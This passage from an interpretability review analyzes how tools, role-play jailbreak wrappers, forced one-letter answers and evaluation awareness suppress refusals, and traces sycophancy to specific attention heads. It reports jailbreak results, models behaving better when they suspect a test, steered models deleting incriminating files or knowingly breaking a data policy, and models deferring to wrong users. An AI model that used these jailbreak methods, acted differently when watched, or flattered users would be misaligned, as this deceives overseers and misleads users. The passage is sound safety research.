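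The model may have inferred a purpose and refused when it seemed bad, but the direction may instead encode the coming refusal. Kwon measured it at the last token before the reply, and the model refused about twice as many requests with a bad purpose as with an innocent one. A direction that encoded only refusal would also separate the refused requests from the answered ones. Perceived harm also changes with the purpose, because reading an ex-partner's messages has a victim, unlike unlocking one's own phone. Kwon calls the experiment exploratory and did not steer along the intent direction.

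Li and Harris did intervene, but report only one example. They used two requests for a tutorial on authentication flaws, one to teach developers to repair them and the other to teach attackers to exploit them. They replaced the layer-16 activation at the last token of the repair request with the one from the attack request. The model's output began with a statement that it could not provide tutorials, followed by an outline of how to repair the flaws. A random replacement of equal size did not produce the partial refusal.

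Because the prompts share a subject, a change of topic is unlikely to explain the effect. But the last token may already have carried a refusal signal by layer 16, in which case the replacement would have transferred that signal along with any representation of purpose. Inserting an activation from an unrelated harmless request, as in Kwon's control, would show whether any activation from another prompt has this effect.

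There is therefore very little causal evidence that refusal depends on the user's purpose. The only such evidence is one replacement in one model, which changed the opening of the reply but did not stop the model from helping. The behavioral evidence is also inconclusive. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026) found that whether a model refused the same cybersecurity request could depend on the earlier conversation, but this doesn't show what the model inferred about the user. When Zhang and colleagues appended words that suggested authorization, defense or education, refusals did not clearly fall, though a single word may not be enough to establish a purpose.

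A stronger test would start with two requests that differ only in their stated purpose. The researcher would swap the two requests' activations along an intent direction, at the words that state the purpose, and see whether the model refuses. The researcher would also ask the model separately what the user intends and how much harm the answer could do. If the swap changed refusal and the judgment of intent but not the judgment of harm, purpose would affect refusal independently of judged harm.

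## Task framing: tools, role-play and the belief of being tested

A stated purpose is hard to separate from harm, but other context can change whether a model refuses an identically worded request. The request may appear in an ordinary conversation, alongside tools that could carry it out, in a role-play, or in a scenario that looks like a safety test. If the model perceives equal harm in each case but refuses only in some, the framing is an upstream variable separate from perceived harm.

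Behavior alone can't show whether perceived harm stayed equal. Suppose a model refuses whenever perceived harm *h* exceeds a threshold θ. A frame that lowers *h* by *d* has the same effect on refusals as one that raises θ by *d*, because

h − d > θ exactly when h > θ + d

To tell a change in *h* from a change in θ, a researcher needs a measurement of *h* that doesn't depend on refusal. A frame might also change the response without changing *h* or θ, for example by making a tool call more likely than the opening words of a refusal.

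### Refusals when tools are available

A model with tools can write structured commands that software then executes, such as sending an email or deleting a file. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, tested how tools affect refusal in eight open models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. They took harmful requests from AgentHarm, a benchmark that pairs each task with the functions needed to carry it out, and presented each request in five conditions:

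1. Reference: the system prompt, a standing instruction before the conversation, describes a helpful assistant. There are no tools, and the model has to answer in prose.
2. Agentic framing: the system prompt describes an autonomous assistant that should act through tools, but there are still no tools.
3. Exposure without a push: the tools are visible, but the system prompt no longer urges the model to use them, and the model still has to answer in prose.
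4. Exposure with a push: the same, with the full system prompt from the second condition.
5. Action: the tools are visible and the prompt directs the model to carry out the request with them.

The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each model refused, averaged over three wordings of the instructions.

| Model | Reference | Agentic framing | Exposure, no push | Exposure, push | Action |
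|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1 | 99.0 | 78.7 | 74.4 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 96.9 | 81.1 | 73.0 | 29.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 96.3 | 55.1 | 39.5 | 9.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2 | 97.4 | 71.5 | 64.2 | 60.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5 | 80.6 | 64.2 | 53.5 | 45.4 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5 | 94.0 | 87.1 | 85.0 | 78.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 92.1 | 85.7 | 79.1 | 67.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.8 | 98.1 | 88.9 | 82.6 | 79.4 |

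Describing the model as an autonomous agent had no consistent effect. Showing it the tools lowered refusals in all eight models, even though the prompt still asked for prose. This accounted for 35 to 88 percent of the total fall in refusals with the full system prompt, and 23 to 62 percent without the push to use tools. Seeing tools they could use was therefore enough to make the models refuse less, even without an order to act.

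The method of counting refusals changed at the same step. In the two conditions without tools, a language model judged the replies. In the three with tools, the researchers checked whether the model had called the relevant function. If they counted every reply without that call as a refusal, this change would have raised the measured refusal rate, so it can't explain the fall in refusals.

A more serious problem is that AgentHarm's requests are for actions that a model without tools can't perform. In the reference condition, the models refused between 23 and 61 percent of even the benign requests. Rodríguez and colleagues did not count replies that cited only a lack of tools, but 65 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to harmful requests were refusals with no stated reason. Some refusals may have disappeared because the tools made the task possible. This could explain much of Gemma-4-12B's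 15.5-point fall, but not Llama-3.1-8B's fall from 94.1 to 9.6 percent, since that model refused only about 32 percent of benign requests in the reference condition.

### A higher threshold, or a different reading

Rodríguez and colleagues tested whether tools change perceived harm by computing one harm direction from conversational prompts and another from prompts with tools. Each direction was the difference in mean activations between harmful and benign requests at the last token before the reply. The conversational direction separated harmful from benign requests with a score of 0.811 to 0.947 in conversation and 0.758 to 0.913 with tools, so most of the information about harm carried over to prompts with tools.

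They then compared refusal rates with and without tools for harmful requests that had similar projections on a common harm direction. In conversation, the models refused nearly all of these requests, whatever the projection. With tools, refusal was close to a step function, with the models mostly complying below a certain projection and refusing above it. Among the third of requests with the lowest projections, refusal rates were 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools than in conversation. The researchers conclude that tools raise the amount of perceived harm needed for a refusal.

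This conclusion depends on the projection measuring perceived harm. That is doubtful at that token, because Zhao and colleagues found that activations there follow refusal. In the models where Rodríguez and colleagues could estimate both directions at the last token, the harm and refusal directions were closely aligned, with cosines at 76 to 97 percent of the highest value that noise would allow. Their harm reading may therefore contain much of the refusal signal, in which case it would predict refusal with tools well simply because it partly measures refusal.

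Equal projections may also represent different amounts of perceived harm with and without tools. Tools shifted the activations along the harm direction, but no more than along random directions. Suppose tools lowered perceived harm by 2 units while a general shift added 2 to every projection. The projections would stay the same, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the threshold had risen. The researcher could check this separately by showing the model the tools and asking how harmful the request is.

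The harm representation also changes between the two settings. Harm directions from different settings had cosines of 0.22 to 0.71, compared with at least 0.94 for directions from different samples of the same setting. To find the source of the difference, the researchers measured how much each neuron in four late MLP layers contributed to a shared harm direction. In the seven dense models, which use all their weights for every token, these contributions correlated at 0.96 or more between samples of the same setting, but at 0.11 to 0.45 between settings.

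They then selected the neurons that contributed more in one setting than in the other and ablated them by setting them to their average values for benign requests. In all seven dense models, ablating a setting's own neurons lowered its final harm reading more than ablating the other setting's neurons did. Ablating a setting's own neurons also had a larger effect than ablating random neurons from the same layers with similar total contributions. A similar test on attention heads gave no consistent result.

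The ablations are good evidence that models compute this reading partly with different neurons when tools are present. They don't show that this difference lowers refusal, because the researchers measured the effect on the internal reading, not on the model's behavior. The neurons might also encode preparation for a refusal or a tool call, given the token where the researchers took the reading.

Refusals with tools were also easier to break. The researchers took requests that a model refused both with tools and in conversation, then searched for added text that would make it comply. Within 40 search steps, the attack broke 83 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals with tools and none in conversation. This is consistent with a higher threshold for refusal with tools, because a small change can move a request below a threshold it barely exceeds. But the search had to target different outputs in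 the two settings, and a tool call may be easier to induce than a prose answer.

### Role-play and the link between harm and refusal

A role-play jailbreak leaves the harmful request visible but wraps it in text that gives the model a part to play. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) wrote four of these wrappers, each with a persona, a scenario and a suffix of task and output instructions. They tested them on four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, using requests from two safety benchmarks. Without a wrapper, the models refused 41.0 to 99.4 percent of requests, depending on the model and benchmark. Averaged over the four wrappers, refusal rates fell to between 0 and 10.4 percent.

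For every harmful request, the researchers wrote a benign one with the same topic, grammatical form and output format. They computed the average difference between harmful and benign activations without a wrapper, *r*, and the corresponding difference with it, δ. Then they measured how much of the original difference remained:

score = (δ·r) / (r·r)

A score of 1 means the difference is as large as before along its original direction, and 0 means none of it remains along that direction. Chowdhury and colleagues call the score harmfulness retention when it is measured at the request's own tokens, and refusal transfer when it is measured at the template tokens that open the reply.

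On requests where role-play had reversed a refusal, retention in the later layers was 0.75 to 0.80, but transfer was only 0.09 to 0.14. These figures are for AdvBench, in the three models that also still refused enough requests under role-play to allow a comparison. The researchers call this pattern safety-relay attenuation, meaning that the model still distinguishes harmful from benign requests while processing them, but the distinction weakens before the reply.

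The score equals the ratio of the two lengths multiplied by the cosine between δ and *r*, so it can fall because the difference shrinks or because it changes direction. In Gemma-2-9B, role-play did both at the start of the reply. The difference shrank to a quarter of its original length, and the score of 0.114 implies a cosine of about 0.46. At the request, the difference kept 95 percent of its length, and the cosine was about 0.85.

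When the model still refused under role-play, transfer was higher but only 0.26 to 0.30, so most of the original difference had disappeared even in these cases. Either the remaining difference is enough to produce a refusal, or the score misses much of what the model uses to refuse.

High retention is also weaker evidence of perceived harm than it seems. The suffix comes after the request, and a token's activations can't depend on later tokens, so the suffix could not have changed the activations at the request even if it changed the model's final judgment. The harmful and benign requests also contain different words, which would keep their activations apart even if the model no longer classified the harmful ones as dangerous. A harm judgment made after the whole prompt would avoid both problems.

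The plain and wrapped prompts for Llama and Qwen also differed in that only the plain ones had a system message describing a helpful assistant. Gemma doesn't accept system messages, so neither version had one, and the pattern still appeared. The missing message therefore can't be the whole explanation, though it may have affected the size of the effect in Llama and Qwen.

### Which parts of the role-play matter

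Chowdhury and colleagues also tested all eight combinations of persona, scenario and suffix, from the plain request to the full wrapper, with the same system message throughout. They counted harmful compliance separately from refusal because a model can stop refusing without giving a harmful answer.

| Component added | Already present | Rise in harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Suffix | 38.4 points |
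| Suffix | Scenario | 53.7 points |
| Persona | Scenario and suffix | 12.4 points |

In prompts without a persona, the scenario and the suffix each had a larger average effect when the other was present. The effect of role-play therefore depends on which elements a prompt combines, and a direction found with one combination may not represent another.

To test whether the activations at the start of the reply affect refusal, the researchers added the missing part of the difference, *r* − δ, to wrapped harmful prompts. At the best settings, this restored refusal in every case where role-play had removed it. Ablating the original difference from plain harmful prompts stopped the models from refusing in up to 96.8 percent of cases. The researchers treat these tests as exploratory because they built and tested each direction on the same requests.

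The repair doesn't show how role-play suppresses refusal. Like the original refusal direction, *r* at the reply tokens mixes refusal with any information about harm. Adding *r* − δ would cause refusals whether role-play had blocked the harm signal or suppressed only the refusal signal.

Later edits on new requests had a similar weakness. In prompts that contained both the scenario and the suffix, the researchers shifted the activations toward their average without the scenario, which lowered harmful compliance in all four models by 13.2 to 71.7 points. But the scenario edit also raised refusals of benign requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma, so the direction also encodes a good deal of general refusal.

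Interchange in Llama-3.1-8B traced some of the scenario's effect to three attention heads in layer 15. Replacing their outputs with those from the prompt without the scenario lowered harmful compliance by 56.2 points, and matched random groups of heads did not reproduce this drop. Inserting their outputs from the scenario prompt into the run without the scenario raised harmful compliance by only 20.5 points. These outputs are therefore important to the scenario's effect, but not enough to reproduce all of it.

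For the suffix, the researchers looked for a chain from an MLP in layer 10 to three attention heads in layer 12. On a small set of 32 requests, replacing the MLP's output lowered harmful compliance by 40.6 points, replacing the heads' outputs lowered it by 34.4, and replacing both lowered it by 53.1. If the MLP acted through those heads, holding them at their original outputs should have weakened the effect of replacing the MLP's output, but that effect did not change.

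Chowdhury and colleagues therefore claim only that the edited components influence the response. They say their experiments don't establish that the weakened difference at the start of the reply mediates the effect of role-play.

### Forcing a one-letter answer

An instruction about the form of the answer can also suppress refusal. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, used WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. When they removed the answer options, Llama-3.1-8B refused some questions in most of ten attempts. It almost never refused the same questions when they included the options and told it to give only a letter.

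The instruction, rather than the options, reduced refusal. For the questions Llama usually refused, the probability of its typical first refusal word was about 0.5 when the prompt included the options without the instruction, and about 0.05 with the instruction. In a separate comparison of the two question formats, the cosine between the activations and the refusal direction fell from about 0.11 to 0.035, close to the 0.03 for benign prompts.

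In Llama, ablating ten heads that promote answer letters lowered the probability of the correct letter from 0.77 to about 0.65 and raised the probability of the refusal word from less than 0.01 to about 0.05. Ablating random heads from the same layers changed little. This suggests that the letter competes with refusal in this model, although most of the lost probability went to other tokens. Ablation didn't restore refusal in Qwen3-8B.

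The experiment did not measure perceived harm, so the model may have represented the danger as strongly as before. A simple explanation for the low refusal reading is that the model was about to write a letter and was no longer preparing the opening words of a refusal.

### Suppressing the belief of being tested

Safety tests often give a model an opportunity to misbehave in an invented scenario. Recent models sometimes recognize these scenarios as tests, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model behaves well only because it represents the situation as a test, that representation is upstream of its good behavior, and suppressing it should cause misbehavior.

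Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes one such experiment, in which researchers steered against sparse features linked to artificial or suspicious content. They also steered against vectors derived from pairs of contrasting sentences, such as one that describes an assistant in a test and one that describes it in a real conversation. On 100 scenarios, the unedited model mentioned more than 80 percent of the time that it might be in a test, and it never misbehaved. Every vector made these remarks less frequent. The misbehavior rate was between 0 and 5 percent with most vectors and reached at most 8 or 9 percent.

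Steering along ten random features of equal size reduced the remarks less and caused no misbehavior, so a general disturbance is unlikely to explain the result for the chosen features. The control is less convincing for the sentence-pair vectors because the researchers did not match the random features to them in size.

Anthropic repeated the experiment in later models with different tests and controls:

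| Model | Test | Effect of suppressing test awareness | Random controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Invented scenarios | Misbehavior rose from 0 to at most 8–9% | No misbehavior |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Blackmail | Slight rise with some vectors | No rise |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Research sabotage and framing someone for crimes | No change | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Deception and sycophancy | Worse with some vectors, better with others | Sometimes changes of similar size |
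| Claude Mythos Preview | Simulated conversations and tasks | Moderate rise, mainly in helping with misuse | Smaller or not significant |

The effect also varied between tests of Sonnet 4.5. Misbehavior rose to a few percent in research sabotage scenarios but stayed at zero in financial crime scenarios. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic concluded that test awareness was unlikely to have a severe effect on the deception and sycophancy results, because random vectors sometimes changed the scores as much.

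For Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, Anthropic used better-matched controls, built in the same way as the test-awareness vectors but from pairs of sentences about irrelevant subjects, such as a train arriving or leaving. Suppressing test awareness still had larger effects than these controls on some measures, but it had little effect on power-seeking or self-preservation. The experiments used an early version of the model, which misbehaved less even with steering than two previous Claude models did without steering.

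### What the test vectors may encode

The vectors may represent something other than a belief about tests. The feature for fake or suspicious content, which was among the most effective in Sonnet 4.5's simulated conversations, could encode wariness about anything that seems wrong, whether a staged scenario or a fraudulent email. Suppressing it would then make the model more trusting, even in real use. This would fit the misbehavior Anthropic observed in those conversations, which was mostly passive compliance with harmful instructions rather than pursuit of a harmful goal.

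Anthropic also considers whether the vectors mix test awareness with ethical behavior. The researchers think this is less likely because neither the sentence pairs nor the texts that activate the features refer to good or bad conduct. They acknowledge that steering may have impaired the model's reasoning. In one scenario, the unsteered model refused to delete incriminating files, while the steered model deleted them without discussing the ethics.

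Another example suggests that the model could still recognize wrongdoing. Sonnet 4.5 normally refused to train on user data marked as off-limits, but with the suspicion feature suppressed, it used the data and wrote that it was knowingly violating the policy. In this case, the model still noticed the violation, but the edit changed what it did about it. One transcript can't establish that this is typical, but researchers could check by asking steered models to judge the same actions.

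In a 2026 study cited by Epifantsev and colleagues, Viliana Devbunova found that classifiers trained to separate test prompts from ordinary chat mostly detected the format of benchmarks. Using pairs of prompts that describe the same situation, with and without a statement that it is a test, reduces this problem. Anthropic used such pairs for one probe in Mythos Preview, but the probe was still noisy and agreed only weakly with another method of reading the model's activations.

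*Tim Hua's Shortform* mentions a project to train models that behave differently under evaluation, which offers a way to validate the method. Researchers would know that a belief about testing affects such a model's behavior, so they could check whether suppressing the supposed test direction has the expected effect.

Evidence from unsteered replies is weaker. Anthropic sampled 1,000 replies from an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 and found that the test-awareness features predicted misbehavior slightly better than chance, even in replies that never mentioned a test. The features explained only a small part of the difference between good and bad replies.

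### How often models suspect a test

Models seem to suspect a test much more often in safety evaluations than in ordinary use. Anthropic examined about 2,700 turns of internal coding work by Mythos Preview and found signs of unspoken test awareness in seven (roughly 0.3 percent) and spoken awareness in none. By June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned possible tests significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use. The effects on behavior so far were modest.

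In the most recent measurement, of Claude Mythos 5.2 (released in November 2026), Anthropic had another model inspect readouts of Mythos's activations and rate test awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readouts connect awareness to a specific choice, not just that Mythos noticed a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

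cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behavior, including whether it made the model better or worse. The objection is sound, because a judge can link a readout to a choice without any evidence that the choice would have been different otherwise. The direction of the effect isn't obvious either. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, the researchers describe cases where the model silently suspected a test and behaved well. In other cases, it seemed to know that it was in a test of whether it would refuse, and complied anyway. Most of these transcripts came from an early version, and the researchers chose them because monitoring had flagged them, so they don't show how common either pattern is.

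*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that used the prompt to change Claude Fable 5.2's belief about whether it was being tested. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stronger safeguards. With one added line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the share of attempts in which the model took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34 to 7 percent. In Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57 to 53 percent.

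This effect is much larger than those in the steering experiments, but peralice calls the work very tentative. The comparison tests only one added line, which peralice picked as the most telling change from an earlier post. It also uses an environment where the models were already known to cheat. The added line may also have hinted at how to behave, just as an order to deceive can change a model's answer without changing what it believes. A control line describing a speed benchmark would help separate the effect of believing it is a test from the effect of a hint that conduct matters.

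### Perception, threshold or response

The evidence for a changed threshold is strongest for tools, where refusals fell most among requests with low harm readings. But the same study found that the harm representation also changed somewhat, and the harm readings probably partly reflected refusal. For role-play, the evidence suggests that the change occurs after the model first processes the request, but it can't distinguish a weaker judgment of harm from a weaker refusal signal. The one-letter instruction most likely acts on the response, since it replaces the words that would begin a refusal.

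Test awareness has the opposite effect, making some models behave better, and the evidence for where it acts is the weakest. The off-limits data example is consistent with a lower threshold for avoiding wrongdoing, while a general loss of wariness would be a change in perception. Suppression had small and uneven effects, which also suggests that most of Claude's good behavior in these tests doesn't depend on the directions Anthropic suppressed.

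Adding a harmfulness direction in increasing amounts, at the tokens of the request, could distinguish the three explanations:

| What the frame changes | Effect of adding harm | Model's own harm judgment under the frame |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived harm | Refusal returns once the lost amount is restored | Lower than without the frame |
| Threshold | Refusal returns, but only at a higher total level of harm | Unchanged |
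| Response | Refusal doesn't return, or returns only at very high strength | Unchanged |

The researcher would need to measure the harm judgment in a separate run, with the frame in place and neutral answer labels. The direction would also have to work equally well in every frame. A single direction from ordinary conversation might not, since harm directions with and without tools have low cosine similarity. Adding it could then fail to restore refusal even if the frame had changed only perceived harm.

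## Sycophancy: the user's opinion and the act of agreeing

A model infers whether it is being tested, but in sycophancy the user directly states the opinion that influences its answer. Editing a model's activations can make it less sycophantic, either by weakening its tendency to agree or by removing its information about what the user believes. Removing that information also prevents the model from learning from the user.

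### Agreement, knowledge and praise

Suppose a user says that 18 − 12 is 5 and asks what the model thinks. Let *c* be the user's answer, *y* the model's answer and *a* the correct answer. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* defines two kinds of agreement:

- Sycophantic agreement: y = c, and c ≠ a
- Genuine agreement: y = c, and c = a

Agreement is also sycophantic only if the model can answer correctly on its own. A model that can't subtract might output 5 even if the user hadn't suggested it, and accepting the user's answer may be reasonable when the model has none of its own. The researchers therefore kept only questions that the model reliably answered correctly when the user gave no opinion. The correct answer had to be at least 2.7 times as probable as the next candidate, and the model had to give it in at least 40 of 50 samples.

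Sycophantic praise is exaggerated praise of the user, such as calling someone brilliant for asking about 18 − 12. It can accompany either agreement or disagreement. Praise can't be checked against a correct answer, so the researchers made it clearly excessive by having the user introduce themselves as a mathematics professor. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) later proposed a general standard that praise is excessive if it exceeds what the user's contribution and expected ability warrant. By that measure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised users in 41.9 percent of replies on moral questions and 0.3 percent on chemistry.

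### Three directions and their geometry

The nine datasets in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* cover simple arithmetic and facts, such as which country a city is in or what a Spanish word means. The researchers combined true and false user claims with replies that agreed or disagreed, and added praise to some replies. They recorded activations at the token that ends the reply. For each behavior, they computed a difference-in-means direction between replies with and without it.

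In Qwen3-30B, the main model, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine of about 0.99 in the early layers. The cosine began to fall around layer 10, reached about 0.07 by layer 25, and rose somewhat after layer 30. The praise direction had a cosine below 0.2 with both at every layer. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

The researchers conclude that models represent the two kinds of agreement separately. But the same geometry could arise from two more general variables, one for whether the reply agrees with the user and one for whether the reply is false. Let *s* be the strength of the falsehood signal relative to the agreement signal. If all four combinations of claim and reply are equally common, the two directions are proportional to

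sycophantic agreement = (1, s)

genuine agreement = (1, −s)

and their cosine is (1 − s²) / (1 + s²). In a layer that represents agreement but not yet falsehood, *s* is 0 and the cosine is 1. When the two signals are equally strong, the cosine is 0. A cosine of 0.07 corresponds to *s* ≈ 0.93.

Results from the early layers fit this account. In Llama-3.3-70B, a classifier based on early activations mistook 42 percent of sycophantic replies for genuine agreement, but almost none for disagreement. The low cosine in later layers could therefore arise without a variable specific to sycophancy.

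### Steering and removing the directions

The researchers then steered three models along each direction. The table gives the average change across layers, in percentage points.

| Model | Direction | Change in that behavior | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
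| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

Each direction mainly changed its own behavior, but this is weak evidence that the two kinds of agreement are separate, because a single general agreement direction would have produced the same pattern. Before steering, the models agreed with essentially every true claim and almost no false ones, so the researchers added the sycophantic direction and subtracted the genuine one. Adding a general direction would have increased only agreement with false claims, because agreement with true claims was already at its maximum. Subtracting it would have reduced only agreement with true claims, because agreement with false ones was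 already near zero.

A harder test avoids this problem. On 2,451 questions that invite common misconceptions, Qwen3-30B agreed with a false claim in 49.8 percent of replies and with a true claim in 6.2 percent. Subtracting the sycophantic direction lowered these figures to 45.3 and 6.0 percent. Adding the genuine direction raised them to 50.7 and 9.1 percent. A general agreement direction should have changed both rates more evenly, so the two directions seem to have different, though small, effects. The researchers did not check whether the model knew the answers, so it may have agreed with some false claims out of ignorance.

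A direction that mixes agreement and falsehood would also explain this selectivity. Subtracting (1, s) pushes the model away from both agreement and falsehood. Both pushes favor correcting the user when the user is wrong, but they roughly cancel when the user is right.

The researchers also removed the directions for one behavior and tested whether they could still detect the others. In later layers, detection failed only for the behavior whose directions they had removed. That failure was almost guaranteed, because the detector measured activation along a removed direction. The continued detection of the other behaviors is more informative, as is the finding that steering a behavior stayed selective after the researchers removed the directions for the other two. But if *s* is close to 1, the two agreement directions are already at right angles, so removing one leaves the other intact, including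 any general agreement signal it contains.

There is strong evidence that models represent praise separately from agreement, but weaker evidence that they have a distinct variable for sycophantic agreement. The measurements also come from the end of the reply, after the model has agreed or disagreed, so they can't show what led it to agree.

### Three versions of a question

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, examined the moment just before the answer. They gave Llama-3.1-8B multiple-choice questions from science, medicine and engineering, and began the reply for it with "I believe the answer is (", so that the next token had to be a letter. In their example, the correct answer is helium:

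| Prompt | Helium | Hydrogen | User's opinion | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | D | B | None | D |
| Opinion | D | B | "I believe the answer is (B)" | B |
| Label-swapped | B | D | None | B |

The answer changes from D to B in both altered prompts. In the opinion prompt, the model changes its answer to agree with the user. In the label-swapped prompt, it still picks helium and correctly reports the new letter. A component that only helps find and report an answer should matter equally in both cases, while one that carries the user's opinion should matter only in the opinion prompt, because the swapped prompt contains no opinion.

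The comparison works only if the model reads the options instead of recalling a memorized letter. Chen and colleagues therefore kept only questions that the model answered correctly in the plain prompt and after every swap of labels or answer texts. For 32.8 percent of these questions, at least one wrong opinion changed Llama's answer, and they used those questions for the rest of the study.

To find where the change arises, they used interchange at the last token, patching from the plain run into each altered run one layer at a time. A logit is the score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. Let Δ be the logit of the plain run's answer minus the logit of the altered run's answer, here D minus B. The normalized logit difference is

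(Δ after patching − Δ in the altered run) / (Δ in the plain run − Δ in the altered run)

Suppose D leads B by 4 in the plain run, and B leads D by 2 in the opinion run, so Δ is −2. If patching a layer puts D ahead by 1, the normalized difference is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, so the patch undid half of the change. A value of 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery.

In the label-swapped run, patching had almost no effect before layer 17, where the effect rose sharply. In the opinion run, the effect began to rise around layer 12. Something at the last token was therefore shifting the model toward the user's answer about five layers before the model retrieved any answer. The answer itself was not yet readable at those earlier layers. Converting each layer's activations directly into letter probabilities gave all four letters close to the chance level of 25 percent through layer 16.

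### Opinion heads and answer-retrieval heads

Chen and colleagues repeated the patching for individual attention heads. From layer 17 on, the heads that mattered in one altered run also mattered in the other, with a correlation of 0.85 between their effects. The researchers call the strongest of these answer-retrieval heads. For earlier heads, the correlation was only 0.26, largely because they did very little in the swapped run. A few of these earlier heads had large effects in the opinion run, and the researchers call them opinion heads.

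Probes support the distinction. In the opinion run, the output of the opinion heads strongly encoded the wrong answer the user had named, but not the correct answer. In the plain run, their output strongly encoded neither. Answer-retrieval heads encoded whichever answer the model was about to give, including the user's wrong answer when the model was about to agree with it.

The effect is concentrated in Llama. Patching four opinion heads from the plain run lowered the share of sycophantic answers from 100 percent (the starting point by design) to 13.5 percent, a much larger effect than any of Frank's candidate trigger heads had on refusal. The other two models needed more heads:

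| Model | Last layer before answer retrieval | Heads patched | Sycophantic answers left | Largest accuracy gain from ablating one head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 4 | 13.5% | 44 points |
| Mistral-7B | 17 | 10 | 18.6% | 16.0 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27 | 10 | 23.0% | 17.8 points |

The last column gives the gain on prompts with a wrong opinion. Ablating any one of these heads lowered accuracy on plain prompts by at most about 6 points. Ablating a small group of heads in Llama removed most of the sycophancy with little loss of accuracy on plain prompts. General damage to the model is unlikely to explain the gains, since it would not make a model answer more questions correctly. But the group result is somewhat optimistic, because the researchers ranked the heads by their scores on these same two measures.

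### What the opinion heads carry

In the original prompts, the opinion heads might have responded only to the letter B. Chen and colleagues tested this by changing how the user expressed the opinion:

| Form of the opinion | Correlation with the original effects | Shared among the top ten heads |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form trivia answer, with no letters | 0.85 | 8 |
| Different answer proposed after the model's first reply | 0.73 | 8 |
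| Description that shares no words with the answer | 0.86 | 8 |
| Doubt without an alternative ("Are you sure?") | 0.27 | 4 |

In the most informative test, the user describes an answer without naming it, for example describing hydrogen as the lightest and most abundant element. Largely the same heads still mattered, so they can't just be copying a letter or word from the opinion into the answer.

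The opinion heads seem to carry a pointer that later layers use to look up the user's answer. To test this, Chen and colleagues took head outputs from one trivia question and inserted them into an unrelated one. Outputs from answer-retrieval heads made the first question's wrong answer more likely, while those from opinion heads had about one fifth of that effect. A pointer should transfer less well than a representation of the answer itself, because most of its meaning depends on the prompt it came from.

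These results fit an upstream variable, the user's opinion, better than a variable for sycophancy. A variable for sycophancy would encode whether the model will defer to the user, and it would not need to identify a particular answer. The opinion heads identify the answer the user favors before the model has retrieved its own. The retrieval heads later use that information, which influences the final answer.

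Chen and colleagues kept only questions on which the model deferred to the user, though, so it is unclear whether the heads encode only the user's opinion or also part of the decision to defer. Running the same probes on questions where the model did not defer would settle this. The signal should be just as strong on those questions if the heads encode only the opinion, and weaker if part of the decision has already happened by that point.

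It is also unclear whether the variable is specific to the user. The researchers compared Llama with its base version, which has no fixed notion of a user, using the bare sentence "The answer is (B)." in place of the opinion. Seven of the ten strongest early heads were the same in both versions, but the heads that were strongest after chat training had less than half as much effect in the base model (0.051 against 0.116). The answer-retrieval heads hardly differed. Chat training thus seems to have strengthened an existing response to answers asserted in the text. If these are the same heads as in the main experiment, "asserted answer" would describe their content better than "user's opinion".

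### Doubt without an alternative

When the user only says "Are you sure?", the opinion heads have no proposed answer to identify. Some of the heads that mattered in this case had the opposite effect when the user named an alternative. Several of the heads that mattered encoded the model's original, correct answer after the user expressed doubt. Replacing their output with their output from before the doubt helped restore that answer, so Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress it.

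*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports that the heads that best predicted a switch from a correct to an incorrect answer were in the middle layers, and that they attended more to the user's words of disagreement just before the second answer. Mistral used largely different heads for doubt and for stated opinions, so removing the opinion heads may leave a model just as vulnerable to a user who only sounds doubtful. Gemma gave in to doubt on only 12 usable questions, too few for the researchers to test it.

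### Correct information from the user

If the opinion heads carry the user's answer whether it is right or wrong, ablating them should also stop the model from accepting corrections. Chen and colleagues did not test this. Their prompts contained either a wrong opinion or none, and the model already knew every answer, so ignoring the user could only help. The table gives the outcomes we would expect:

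| Model's own answer | User's opinion | Expected answer without the opinion heads |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right, so sycophancy falls |
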